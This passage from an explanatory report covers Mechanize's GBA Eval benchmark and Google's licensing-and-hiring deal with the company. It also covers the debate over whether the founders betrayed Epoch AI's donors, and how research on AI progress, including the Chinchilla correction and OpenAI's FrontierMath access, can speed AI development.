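Yang and colleagues recorded button presses for several games, such as those needed to finish the first few levels. The grader sends the same presses to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, an emulator with a reputation for accuracy, and compares their pictures frame by frame. The team left out the few games with extra hardware in the cartridge, such as a motion or light sensor, because that hardware could make the results less predictable.

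Two other sets of tests check the console's sound and the finer details of how its hardware behaves. The gameplay recordings count most towards the overall score, according to Epoch AI, which now tracks results on its former employees' benchmark. Cheating on the recordings would be hard, because a model would have to reproduce thousands of frames from games it might not have seen.

By June 2026 the benchmark site Codesota listed scores for ten models:

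| Model | Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | 0% |

These scores predate the strongest current models, so they don't show what AI can do now. At the time, there was a wide gap in scores between OpenAI and Anthropic on one side and everyone else, including Google, on the other.

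Little can be concluded from the exact order. The test consists of one project, and Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model beat two versions of its larger Opus model. Yang and colleagues warned that the ranking may not reflect general skill at software engineering. A full benchmark would also test skills such as finding faults and working with a large existing codebase. Mesen2 is also open-source, so some models may have learned from its code in training, which would make the task less like building something new.

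In GBA Eval, as in replication training, the model builds a program and the grader compares it with an existing one. Good tasks take a lot of work to make. For this one, Mechanize had to choose games, record play, adapt Mesen2 and work out how to score the differences.

### Customers, staff and funding

Mechanize describes its customers as "top AI labs" and doesn't name them in its account of GBA Eval. It hasn't published its revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of the market it has. Other companies sell similar products. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reported that one of these rivals had bought another in July 2026.

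Mechanize had about 35 employees by August 2026, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). Its latest funding came in April 2026, according to 智东西, when it raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation. Its investors also include Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

Investors would have received a little under 2 percent of the company for their $9.1 million. A start-up that sells such a small share may not need much cash, perhaps because its customers already pay well. It may also want to bring in particular investors or establish a higher valuation. Mechanize's valuation is unusually high for such a small company, but it is based on what a few investors agreed to pay for a small stake.

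### The deal with Google

On 5 August 2026 *Business Insider* reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. 鞭牛士Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026) summarizes the story in detail. The story relied on four unnamed people, who said that the talks had lasted several weeks and the details could still change. Under the deal, Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff. One of the four said that Google would also license Mechanize's technology, and that the new staff would probably work on evaluating and developing models. Both companies declined to comment.

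The licence under discussion was non-exclusive, so Mechanize would keep its technology and could go on selling it to others. 智东西 also reported that Mechanize would continue as a separate company. The headlines that said Google was buying Mechanize therefore misdescribed the proposed deal.

*Business Insider* reported on 11 September that Google had completed the deal, according to another Chinese summary, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him at Google DeepMind from August. More than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved there too, which would be about a third of the company. Guive Assadi had replaced Besiroglu as chief executive of Mechanize, which was expected to continue its other business.

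It isn't known how much Google paid. IT之家 wrote that the financial terms were now public, but the only figure it gave was the $1.5 billion reported as the deal's size during the earlier talks. Its statement that the terms were public may be a mistranslation, since an article about a newly published price would normally include the price.

Google has made several deals of this kind:

| Start-up | Date | Reported price | Who joined Google |
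|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and several researchers |
| Contextual AI | May 2026 | $80 million to $90 million | More than 20 researchers, and chief executive Douwe Kiela |
| Mechanize | August to September 2026 | More than $1.5 billion in the talks; final price unclear | Besiroglu and more than ten engineers |

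The Windsurf figures come from eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI*, and those for Contextual AI from Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026). Companies sometimes choose this arrangement because it gets them the people and technology they want without the competition review that a full purchase could bring.

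If Google paid $1.5 billion, it spent roughly $100 million for each person it hired, compared with about $4 million at Contextual AI. Part of the money would have been for the licence, so this figure doesn't measure what the engineers earned. But it would suggest that Google placed a very high value on Mechanize's environments, its team or getting them quickly. The price in the talks was about three times Mechanize's valuation in April.

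Google had good reason to want help with coding. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code had attracted many programmers, and Google's models had scored 7 percent or less on GBA Eval. IT之家 also mentioned delays to the next Gemini Pro model. The people who moved from Mechanize were mainly working on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final training when developers often add more code and examples of agents at work. So they seem to be helping build Google's models directly, which wasn't part of Mechanize's business.

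Such deals don't guarantee that the new staff will stay. Google rehired Noam Shazeer in 2024 through a similar agreement with Character.AI, the chatbot company he had co-founded. By August 2026 he had left for OpenAI, as 鞭牛士Bianews noted.

It isn't clear whether Erdil and Barnett left Mechanize, or where they went if they did. IT之家 wrote that the company had lost its founding team, but Besiroglu was the only founder it named. Erdil co-wrote the announcement of GBA Eval for Mechanize in May 2026, but that was three months before the deal, so it doesn't show whether he later joined Google.

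## Did the founders owe anything to their funders and colleagues?

People argued about Mechanize mostly on X and the EA Forum, where a post about the launch drew 55 comments. Critics thought Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett had wronged the people who funded and helped Epoch, though nobody seems to have identified a law or contract they broke.

The harshest criticism came from Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Dyos reported that she told Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor". Barnett complained that a prominent member of the effective altruism community had called him a "sellout and traitor", and other commenters thought he meant Elmore.

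When the launch became public, Barnett had already left Epoch, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so", according to Dyos. Mechanize named its investors the same day, so the founders must have raised money while at least two of them still worked at Epoch. It isn't known when they told Sevilla or the board, or whether they spent any of Epoch's time on Mechanize.

### Whether Mechanize used work that donors had paid for

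Michael Dickens, a writer on the EA Forum, made this accusation most clearly, writing that Barnett had taken money for AI safety and was now "allegedly" using the results to start a company that would speed AI up. Dickens thought this was a betrayal if true, but admitted not knowing which results, if any, Mechanize was using.

Dickens first described the donors as people who wanted to slow AI down. Chris Leong, another forum writer and a critic of Mechanize, objected that this might not be true even of Open Philanthropy. Leong thought it more accurate to say that donors wanted to understand AI trends without accidentally helping developers. Dickens crossed out the original phrase and wrote that the donors wanted to use these trends to learn how to make AI safer.

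The correction weakens the charge. A company that speeds AI up works against a donor who paid to slow it down, but a donor who paid for research on trends got that research, even if some of the researchers later did something the donor dislikes.

Barnett denied the accusation. He wrote that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down, and that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and no financial or operational overlap with his earlier work. He added that the founders didn't plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs "in any substantial capacity". He also said that, as far as he knew, the grant that had paid his salary contained no condition about slowing AI down. The public descriptions of Open Philanthropy's grants support him on this point, since they mention understanding and forecasting AI progress but not slowing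 it.

Leong welcomed the denial but thought that words like "meaningfully" were open to interpretation, and asked whether a small amount of old code would count. Barnett found the question unfair, saying that he had denied an accusation made without evidence and people were still treating it as credible. Leong explained that many people in the community had trusted OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor later convicted of fraud, and had regretted it. Those experiences explain the suspicion but are not evidence against Barnett.

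Nobody has publicly shown that any private data, code or benchmark moved from Epoch to Mechanize. The suspicion was reasonable to raise, because Mechanize announced that it would build benchmarks as well as training environments, and Epoch had worked on pilot benchmarks for software engineering and remote work. But the one product Mechanize has released in detail, GBA Eval, uses recordings of old video games and an open-source emulator, so it doesn't seem to draw on Epoch's data. The company's commercial environments are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

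Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked whether Mechanize would have had to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. That depends on what Mechanize used, if anything. Anyone may use figures that Epoch has published. Mechanize's essay on the cost of training tasks, for example, relied on a trend in output length that Epoch had measured. Private material would be different, because American tax law generally forbids a charity to give its insiders valuable property for less than it is worth, and Besiroglu was Epoch's associate director. There is no public record of a payment, which is consistent with Barnett's account but also with Mechanize having used something without paying.

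The founders did take some benefits with them. One commenter, who had talked to people privately, concluded that the founders had gained nothing improper from Epoch's donors, only "less tangible things like skills, reputation". These may have been very valuable. More than a year later, Dina still introduced the founders as former Epoch researchers. Dickens also suspected that knowledge of capability trends had helped Barnett decide that an AI company would be profitable. That is likely, since all three founders had spent years studying the economics of automation. But nearly everyone takes skills and knowledge from one job to the next, and Epoch published most of what the founders learned.

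### How long an obligation might last

Barnett also rejected the idea behind the accusation. He thought it absurd that taking a salary from a charity should bind an employee to its donors' opinions for ever.

A commenter replied that the critics' argument didn't depend on a lifelong obligation. Suppose a new lawyer joins an environmental charity, spends several years building skill and a reputation at its expense, and then goes straight to a logging company for a lot of money. The commenter would call that lawyer something of a traitor, even if the charity's grants had no clause about logging. Governments also sometimes restrict what officials may do for a period after leaving, partly to avoid the appearance of wrongdoing. By that standard, the critics would only need to show that the old job and the new company were suspiciously close, and Barnett would then have to explain why nothing was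 wrong.

The same commenter was still inclined not to blame Barnett. The lawyer in the example joined a charity whose whole purpose was to oppose logging, while Epoch's purpose was to study AI. The government comparison is also weaker than it looks. Senior American officials often have to wait a year or two before lobbying their old departments, but these rules mostly leave them free to choose their next employer. Officials also know about the rules when they take the job, whereas Epoch's staff don't seem to have agreed to anything similar.

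### Whether the founders misled people

A second complaint was that the founders had let people believe they cared about AI safety. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked on safety and forecasting, found it "particularly jarring" that people who had built tools for the public good were now using that work to speed up AI. Ngo then spoke to Besiroglu, who disputed that the founders had ever belonged to the safety community. Ngo accepted that they were a less typical case than the original post had implied, but still thought they had benefited from the community.

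Tao Lin, who had talked with all three founders over several years, supported Besiroglu's account. Lin wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI or strongly in favour of safety. Lin added, "I don't feel betrayed, we were allies in one context, but no longer."

Habryka disagreed and thought they had "clearly communicated safety priorities online". *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the launch, reproduces the exchange. It also quotes Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, saying in January 2025 that AI risks were worth taking seriously and preparing for. His statement is some evidence of how Epoch presented itself, but very little evidence of what the founders had said.

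The public record is clearest for Barnett. One of his defenders on the EA Forum said that for at least two and a half years he had argued publicly, and at great length, against slowing AI down. That would date his public opposition to around the end of 2022, shortly before Epoch asked forum readers for money. Another commenter could think of few people in AI safety who had been as active on the forum, so anyone who wanted to know Barnett's views could have found them.

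Erich Grunewald, another commenter, compared the insults "sell-out" and "traitor" with their dictionary definitions. A sell-out betrays their own principles for convenience, but Barnett appeared to believe that Mechanize would do good. A traitor is gravely disloyal to a person or cause, which for a cause requires having joined it. Grunewald was less sure about Barnett's loyalty to the community, because many people had seen Epoch as a safety organisation and its staff as fellow members. But "traitor" still seemed to him the wrong word for someone who had reached an unusual conclusion about the facts.

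There is less evidence about Erdil and Besiroglu. One commenter who listened to three podcasts featuring the founders was very confident afterward that they didn't accept the usual arguments about AI risk. To the commenter, Barnett and Erdil seemed to be almost openly laughing at those arguments by the last hour of a conversation between them. In another podcast, Erdil argued that developers can shape what an AI system wants, which employers can't do with their workers. Besiroglu and Erdil both rejected the whole "alignment" framing in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, their interview with their investor Dwarkesh Patel, according to his episode description.

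A donor could have learned a lot from these podcasts, but perhaps too late. Patel's interview introduced Erdil and Besiroglu as founders of Mechanize, and at least one of the Epoch recordings that commenters discussed was only a few weeks old when Mechanize launched. Epoch had raised most of its early money by April 2023. That year the two published their paper on explosive growth, in which they treated rapid automation as something to forecast and accepted that rules to restrain it might be prudent. A reader might have guessed that they were relaxed about AI, but not that they would found a company to speed it up.

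Epoch raised money and recruited on a forum where many people were worried about AI. A commenter who reread its fundraising appeal and job advertisements found no specific reference to the safety community, but thought readers could reasonably have assumed that Epoch partly agreed with that community, since it hadn't said otherwise.

In the discussion under Epoch AI's 2022 launch post, a staff member recalled at least three occasions when the team had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. A donor who read that could have concluded that Epoch tried to avoid accidentally helping AI developers. But the staff member was describing past practice, not promising what employees would do after they left.

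Dickens eventually concluded that Barnett might have done nothing wrong. He thought that if anyone had misrepresented Epoch, it was more likely to be the people who founded and ran it, and of the three, only Besiroglu had done so. This distinction seems right, because Besiroglu was associate director from the start and shared responsibility for how Epoch presented itself, while Barnett and Erdil were researchers. But Barnett gave the fullest public defence, and Besiroglu's own reply to this charge is known mainly from a sentence in Ngo's account of a conversation with him.

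What the founders and Epoch told donors in private remains unproved. A commenter who was otherwise critical of people taking drastic action on unpopular views pointed out that donors could have asked about the staff's opinions or demanded some assurance, and that perhaps they did. The accusation would be serious if a donor had asked Besiroglu in 2023 whether he wanted AI to go faster and got a misleading answer, but nobody has claimed that this happened.

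### Whether leaving for profit damages trust

Leong's main argument would apply even if the founders had been completely open. Good forecasting needs people who disagree about AI, because people with the same opinions tend to make the same mistakes. It also needs outsiders who are willing to talk. Leong thought both depended on a kind of trust that the founders had used up for their own benefit, and called this "a massive burning of the commons".

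An engineer at an AI company who is worried about the technology might tell a forecaster which kinds of training data seem to be holding models back, hoping that governments will get a better forecast. But if the forecaster might found a company next year to supply that data, the engineer has a good reason to keep quiet. That makes the forecast worse and hurts every other forecaster who would have kept the information to themselves.

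Leong gave no example of this happening at Epoch. A commenter, TFD, asked several times what information the founders had misused. Leong eventually answered that, at least in Leong's view, they were "recklessly accelerating AI". TFD replied that in this case the real complaint was about what Mechanize does, and that talk of trust and shared information obscured it.

TFD also compared the founders to people who left OpenAI because they thought it was careless about safety, then used what they had learned there to criticise it. If employees must never use their experience against a former employer's interests, those people did wrong too. Few critics of Mechanize would accept that. The critics could distinguish warning the public from making money, but then they would need a rule about profit or harm as well as one about loyalty.

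An Epoch employee who joined the discussion thought Leong's attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that it would be bad for the safety community to rely only on forecasts from its own committed members. Another participant answered that many professions limit how people can use what they learn at work. For example, a doctor can't trade on a patient's secrets, even if the doctor thinks that would be best. The employee replied that doctors and lawyers agree to these rules in advance, and that no such rule existed for AI forecasters.

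The employee was right on that narrow point, and it is hard to blame the founders for breaking a rule that didn't exist. But an action can damage trust without breaking a rule. Leong acknowledged that stricter hiring could narrow the range of opinions at a place like Epoch, and gave this as a reason to wish the founders had never put anyone in that position.

Leong also predicted that Epoch would probably find it harder to raise money, because donors would see more risk in its work. So far the evidence is against this prediction. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Epoch, and Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch so far. No outsider has measured whether people at AI companies have become more guarded with Epoch's researchers.

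Another commenter worried that large rewards could bias people's judgement. A forecaster who thinks AI is safe can start or invest in an AI company, and then stands to lose money by changing their mind. A pessimist has fewer ways to profit, so over time even honest forecasters may drift towards optimism. Judging by the reported talks with Google, the sums in this case were large.

Leong suspected that money had affected the founders' decision, but admitted having no way of knowing. Their earlier scepticism counts against the strongest form of this suspicion, since Barnett at least held his views well before Mechanize existed. It doesn't rule out a milder form, because someone can sincerely believe that faster AI would be good and still choose the best-paid way of acting on that belief.

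### Barnett's complaint about his critics

Barnett thought the reaction showed something wrong with the community. He still considered himself an effective altruist because he believed in using evidence to do good, prioritising the largest problems, and caring about foreigners and animals. He disagreed with most other members only about the speed of AI, where he thought their position rested on doubtful assumptions. In his view, slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value, and the anger at people who rejected it resembled that of a cult.

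Leong called the cult comparison lazy because anyone can make it about any group that disagrees with them. Leong also said this was no longer an academic disagreement, because Barnett had started a company. A community can let philosophers argue that existence is bad on balance and still punish murder. People need freedom to argue so that they can act on better information, but that freedom doesn't protect everything they then do.

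Leong's distinction between argument and action is sound, but it doesn't make "traitor" accurate. Even Leong avoided the word, because it turns one act into a permanent trait, and instead called the founding of Mechanize "a betrayal of sorts". Several other critics of Mechanize also distanced themselves from Elmore. One commenter described the founders and Epoch's donors as trading partners whose values partly overlapped, and wanted effective altruists to be able to make more such trades. Barnett later conceded that his talk of cults had probably made the argument more heated than necessary.

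TFD points out that nearly everyone who felt betrayed thought faster AI was dangerous. If an Epoch researcher had left to campaign for a pause, would anyone have asked what that person owed to donors who disagreed? Hobbhahn had left Epoch to found Apollo Research, a safety organisation, without any comparable outcry. So a good part of the dispute was about whether Mechanize would do harm, though the critics often framed it as one about loyalty.

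### What Epoch and Sevilla said

Epoch shared Mechanize's announcement on X and wished the founders luck. The main EA Forum post described this as feeling like a quiet endorsement. It could also have been ordinary politeness towards colleagues, two of whom were still at Epoch. An Epoch director's joke about getting a communications crisis for a birthday suggests that staff knew the launch would cause trouble, but it isn't evidence that they approved. Epoch didn't immediately comment when *Fortune* asked.

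Sevilla was more forthcoming. Around the time of the launch, he wrote on X that on balance he supported faster AI development so that people could benefit sooner. He wasn't very worried about a violent takeover by AI, but he was worried about concentration of power and about people gradually losing influence as AI did more. On the EA Forum, he explained that he had helped to start Epoch to get better evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He wrote that he had tried to be open about this, but that he had changed his mind often and announcing every change took time.

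One commenter at first used Sevilla's post to argue that nobody should have been surprised by Mechanize, then realised that Sevilla had written it only that day. The commenter looked for older evidence and found a post from January 2025 in which Sevilla called slowing AI down a mistake. That same month, Sevilla also wrote that he took AI risks seriously. The two statements are compatible, because a person can want to prepare for a danger without wanting to delay the technology. But a donor from 2022 or 2023 can't learn from either statement what Sevilla thought at the time.

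Sevilla stressed that he spoke only for himself. He wrote that Epoch's staff held a range of views, and he thought this helped them work out what would happen. This is a fair defence of the institute, though a director has more influence than other employees over which projects go ahead. One critic thought Epoch's mistake was choosing projects that were likely to help developers, such as tests of how well AI can use a computer, rather than hiring the three founders.

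Leong believed that poor judgement by some employees had affected Epoch's more subjective work, but still went to Epoch first for many questions. None of the critics pointed to a published figure that enthusiasm for AI had distorted.

### Sevilla's family

The remark that caused most offence was Sevilla's statement that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI. He said it could matter a great deal to some of his older relatives whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20.

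A forum user quoted this as an admission that Sevilla was working on Mechanize for selfish reasons. The user had wrongly assumed that Sevilla had joined the company, and withdrew the comment after Sevilla corrected the mistake. Sevilla also replied that he had turned down chances to work at major AI companies because he thought Epoch did more good. He considered it normal to put the people closest to him first, and was frustrated that others expected him to pretend he didn't.

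Sevilla also said he wouldn't wait 100 years to cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold, to 0.15 percent. He added that he didn't think the world faced such a choice.

His answer makes sense for someone who mainly cares about people alive today, since nearly all of them would die during the wait and never benefit from the safer technology. For someone who gives equal weight to future generations, the wait looks well worth it because it removes most of the risk for everyone born later. Many effective altruists hold the second view, and TFD argued that this, more than selfishness, separated them from Sevilla.

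Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing effective altruist, didn't think that effective altruism required people to care about strangers as much as about their own families. A commenter called Jason suggested a narrower objection. He argued that a politician may favour their own mother in private life but not when voting on a law, and that people who work on AI impose risks on others in a similar way. TFD answered that nothing Epoch did could help Sevilla's relatives in particular, because they would benefit only if AI went well, in which case everyone else would too.

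Jason replied that groups of people can still have different interests. Someone over about 55 might sensibly accept more risk for faster medical progress, because they have less time to wait. A person who thinks mostly about elderly relatives could therefore give too little weight to children. This is a real source of bias, but a parent of young children could be biased the other way, and Epoch could hardly employ only people without families. The bias would matter more if Epoch decided how fast AI should develop, but its main product is measurements that other people can check.

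### Whether Epoch should have returned money

One commenter asked whether an organisation whose views change should offer to return its unspent donations. The commenter gave the example of a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate, and which shouldn't use money from progressives to promote its new position, even if it was sincere when it raised it. Epoch's appeal of February 2023 had covered its costs up to September 2025, so it might have been spending money from safety-minded donors after its own outlook had shifted.

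The amount at stake would have been modest, roughly $1.4 million. The appeal's final year was budgeted at $3.42 million, and about five months of it remained after the launch. Epoch had since raised other money, so nobody could say exactly which dollars were left.

The commenter didn't claim that Epoch owed a refund, saying that any change at Epoch was much smaller than in the example and that donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Another participant asked whether 80,000 Hours should also repay its donors, since it had recently moved its focus to AI. If every change of emphasis created a debt, charities would find it risky to act on new information.

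The argument for a refund would be stronger if Epoch had stopped doing the work it described in the appeal, or had hidden a change of purpose from its donors. Sevilla's opinions changed and three employees left, but Epoch went on publishing the same kind of research on compute, data and algorithms. The commenter's broader point still deserves attention. Donors like to fund charities for several years at a time so that the charities can plan, but the longer the period, the more likely that the people who spend the money will think differently from those who asked for it.

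### The funders and the Google deal

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the departures, so we can only infer its view from its grants. It made a large grant to Epoch in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, but we don't know whether it had heard about the company when it agreed to the grant. The later grants are better evidence. By October 2026 it had had 18 months to think about what happened, and it gave Epoch more than ever, so it evidently didn't consider Epoch's conduct a reason to stop. The grants don't show whether it approved of the founders, who no longer worked at Epoch.

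The Google deal doesn't appear to have set off a second dispute on the same scale, but it bears on the arguments made in 2025. Some people had thought the anger excessive because most start-ups with huge ambitions fail. Others had defended Mechanize as an alternative to the race for superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, had welcomed what looked like a push towards specialised AI, and one of the company's investors had been more worried by the "geniuses in a data center" that leading developers wanted to build. Ngo had objected that a system able to carry out long projects and coordinate with others was about as unspecialised as a product could be.

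IT之家 reported that Besiroglu and some of Mechanize's engineers have moved to Google DeepMind. The move makes it harder to defend Mechanize as an alternative to the leading developers, but it adds little to the case that Besiroglu betrayed Epoch's donors. He had been due to leave Epoch about 15 months earlier, and Google was presumably paying for what he had built at Mechanize.

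## How measuring AI progress can speed it up

Much of the quarrel over loyalty was about harm, which depends on how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of Epoch's research and the people who left it. Research on AI progress can speed it up in at least four ways. AI companies can use published findings to plan, trend charts can attract investment, benchmarks can help developers choose between methods, and researchers can take what they have learned into a company. All of this work is dual use, because it also helps people who want to make AI safer.

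### Findings that help AI companies plan

The best-documented example is a correction to Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind paper behind the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and estimated the best ratio in three ways. Two gave about 20. For the third, DeepMind fitted the scaling law to all its results at once, and the constants it published implied a ratio of about 70.

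Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to find out why. The team was Mechanize's three future founders and Josh You, also of Epoch. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they took it from a chart in the paper, which they downloaded in a format that stores the exact position and colour of every dot. The position gave a model's size and training compute, and the colour gave its error to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 models this way, left out five with unusually high errors, and fitted the formula again:

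| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's constants | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | About 70 |
| Epoch's constants | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | About 20 |

DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values because they had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up. The same fault had made their results look far too certain. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

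Epoch's formula implies that a developer using 70 tokens per parameter on Chinchilla's training budget would waste about 15 percent of its compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so the waste equals about five weeks of growth. But DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter, and other developers already knew that rule, so only someone who relied on the published constants would have made this mistake.

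Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) built on the correction in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They noticed that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15.2 percent from those implied by its descriptions of the models. When they refitted the scaling law with Epoch's code, the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used, which gave developers more reason to trust a rule they were already using.

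A company with its own data has even less to gain from the corrected constants. The best ratio seems to depend on the quality of the text, so a leading developer would want to run its own experiments anyway, but it could still learn a better way to analyse them. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Epoch's technique to read data from a chart of Meta's experiments for Llama 3. Meta had used a popular shortcut, which fits a simple curve to models trained with the same compute. The paper found that the shortcut overestimated the best amount of training text by about 60 percent. For Llama 3's largest model, following the shortcut exactly would waste 6.5 percent of the compute.

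They put the cost at $1.4 million, but at an H100's usual 16-bit speed it would be about twice that. A saving of 6.5 percent equals about two weeks of growth in training compute. Czech and colleagues weren't at Epoch, and Meta's own staff could have done the same check. The saving applies mainly to the largest models, because developers often overtrain smaller ones on purpose.

The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues allowed anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for a run of 10^26 FLOP or more, and they wrote that a tighter estimate would save developers a meaningful share of the compute. But a company would have to run new experiments to get one. The published correction probably saved a careless developer a few weeks at most, and a careful one almost no time.

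### Attention and investment

A chart that shows steady growth can persuade investors that more spending will bring better AI. Epoch AI also sells its help directly to investors. Its *Work with our experts* offers forecasts of the AI market and answers within 24 hours to clients on a retainer.

It isn't clear whether any of this advice led to more investment. An investor might also use it to avoid a bad data-centre project or to sell shares. Epoch's best-known early paper made growth look slower by replacing OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months with one of about six. OpenAI had published its chart in 2018, before Epoch existed, so investors would have had something similar anyway.

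Even a large effect on spending would save little time. Suppose Epoch's work raised the world's spending on AI infrastructure by 1 percent, or almost $10 billion a year. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so an extra 1 percent would put it about four days ahead:

365 × ln(1.01) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 4 days

One percent is probably much too high, since investors can also see the products and sales of AI companies. Epoch may have had more influence before ChatGPT came out, when fewer people were paying attention, but nobody has measured it.

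### FrontierMath and OpenAI

A developer with its own copy of a benchmark could train on the problems, which would spoil the test. It could also keep them out of training and use them to test many experimental models to see which changes help. A commenter on LessWrong thought the second use mattered more. Testing dozens of small models helps a developer improve its next one, while testing a finished model only measures how good it is.

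Epoch gave OpenAI that kind of access to FrontierMath. Nat Friedman, later an investor in Mechanize, had paid for a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for 50 "holdout" problems that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would get only the questions for those. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

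More than 60 mathematicians contributed. A commenter estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that contributors earned $300 to $1,000 per problem and that the whole project cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks. Many didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work or would receive it.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported that it scored 25.2 percent on the benchmark. The previous best was 2.0 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a new version of the FrontierMath paper that day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't explain that OpenAI had most of the problems.

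In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Besiroglu replied for Epoch and apologised. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding or its access to the data until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

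Epoch was more critical of itself in a later account. It said the contract had only barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, and had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch had asked for that permission before the November announcement and got it shortly before o3. According to Epoch AI, Sevilla wrote in June 2025 that Epoch had told only the contributors who asked. The contract therefore doesn't explain why so many mathematicians didn't know there was a corporate sponsor.

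The holdout set also caused confusion. Besiroglu first wrote as if it already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing it and couldn't vouch for OpenAI's score until it had run its own test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that the set wouldn't help much because OpenAI would have the questions and could pay other mathematicians to solve them. Romer was right that this made the set a weak safeguard against a company determined to cheat, but it would still protect against accidental training on the solutions.

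### Whether FrontierMath helped OpenAI build better models

OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is believable because work on the commissioned problems seems to have started only around September 2024, three months before OpenAI announced o3.

The benchmark would also have been a poor guide for small experiments at first. A model that scores 2 percent solves six of 300 problems, and a new method that raises the score to 3 percent adds only three more, which could easily be luck. FrontierMath became more useful for comparing methods as models improved, but it contained many mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, together 42 percent of the benchmark.

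There is more reason to worry about later models, since OpenAI could use the problems throughout their development. The promise Besiroglu described covered training, but he didn't say whether OpenAI could test experimental models. Several commenters asked Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it.

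There is good evidence that OpenAI had an advantage over other companies, but no evidence that it used this to make faster progress. It did get a striking result to advertise. Some people in the discussion thought the benchmark was worth having despite the risk, because it showed the public how quickly AI was improving at mathematics.

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. In June it added that it would own any future benchmark it developed, name the funders at release and offer AI companies equal access, either by publishing the benchmark or by selling access to any company that wanted it.

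These rules didn't undo the original contract. Epoch still warns readers on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. OpenAI has also remained a client, and Epoch lists a 2026 payment from it for an audit of the FrontierMath data.

*About FrontierMath* describes Epoch AI's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which uses problems that mathematicians haven't solved. Epoch therefore has no solutions to give a sponsor, but OpenAI paid for work on a "verifier" for this benchmark too. If the verifier is a program that checks answers, a developer with a copy could use it as a grader for reinforcement learning, so the terms of access still matter.

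Giving developers equal access to a benchmark is fairer and makes their scores easier to compare, but it doesn't necessarily slow AI down. If every developer can use the benchmark to choose its methods, the total effect on progress could be larger than if only one can.

### What the founders took with them

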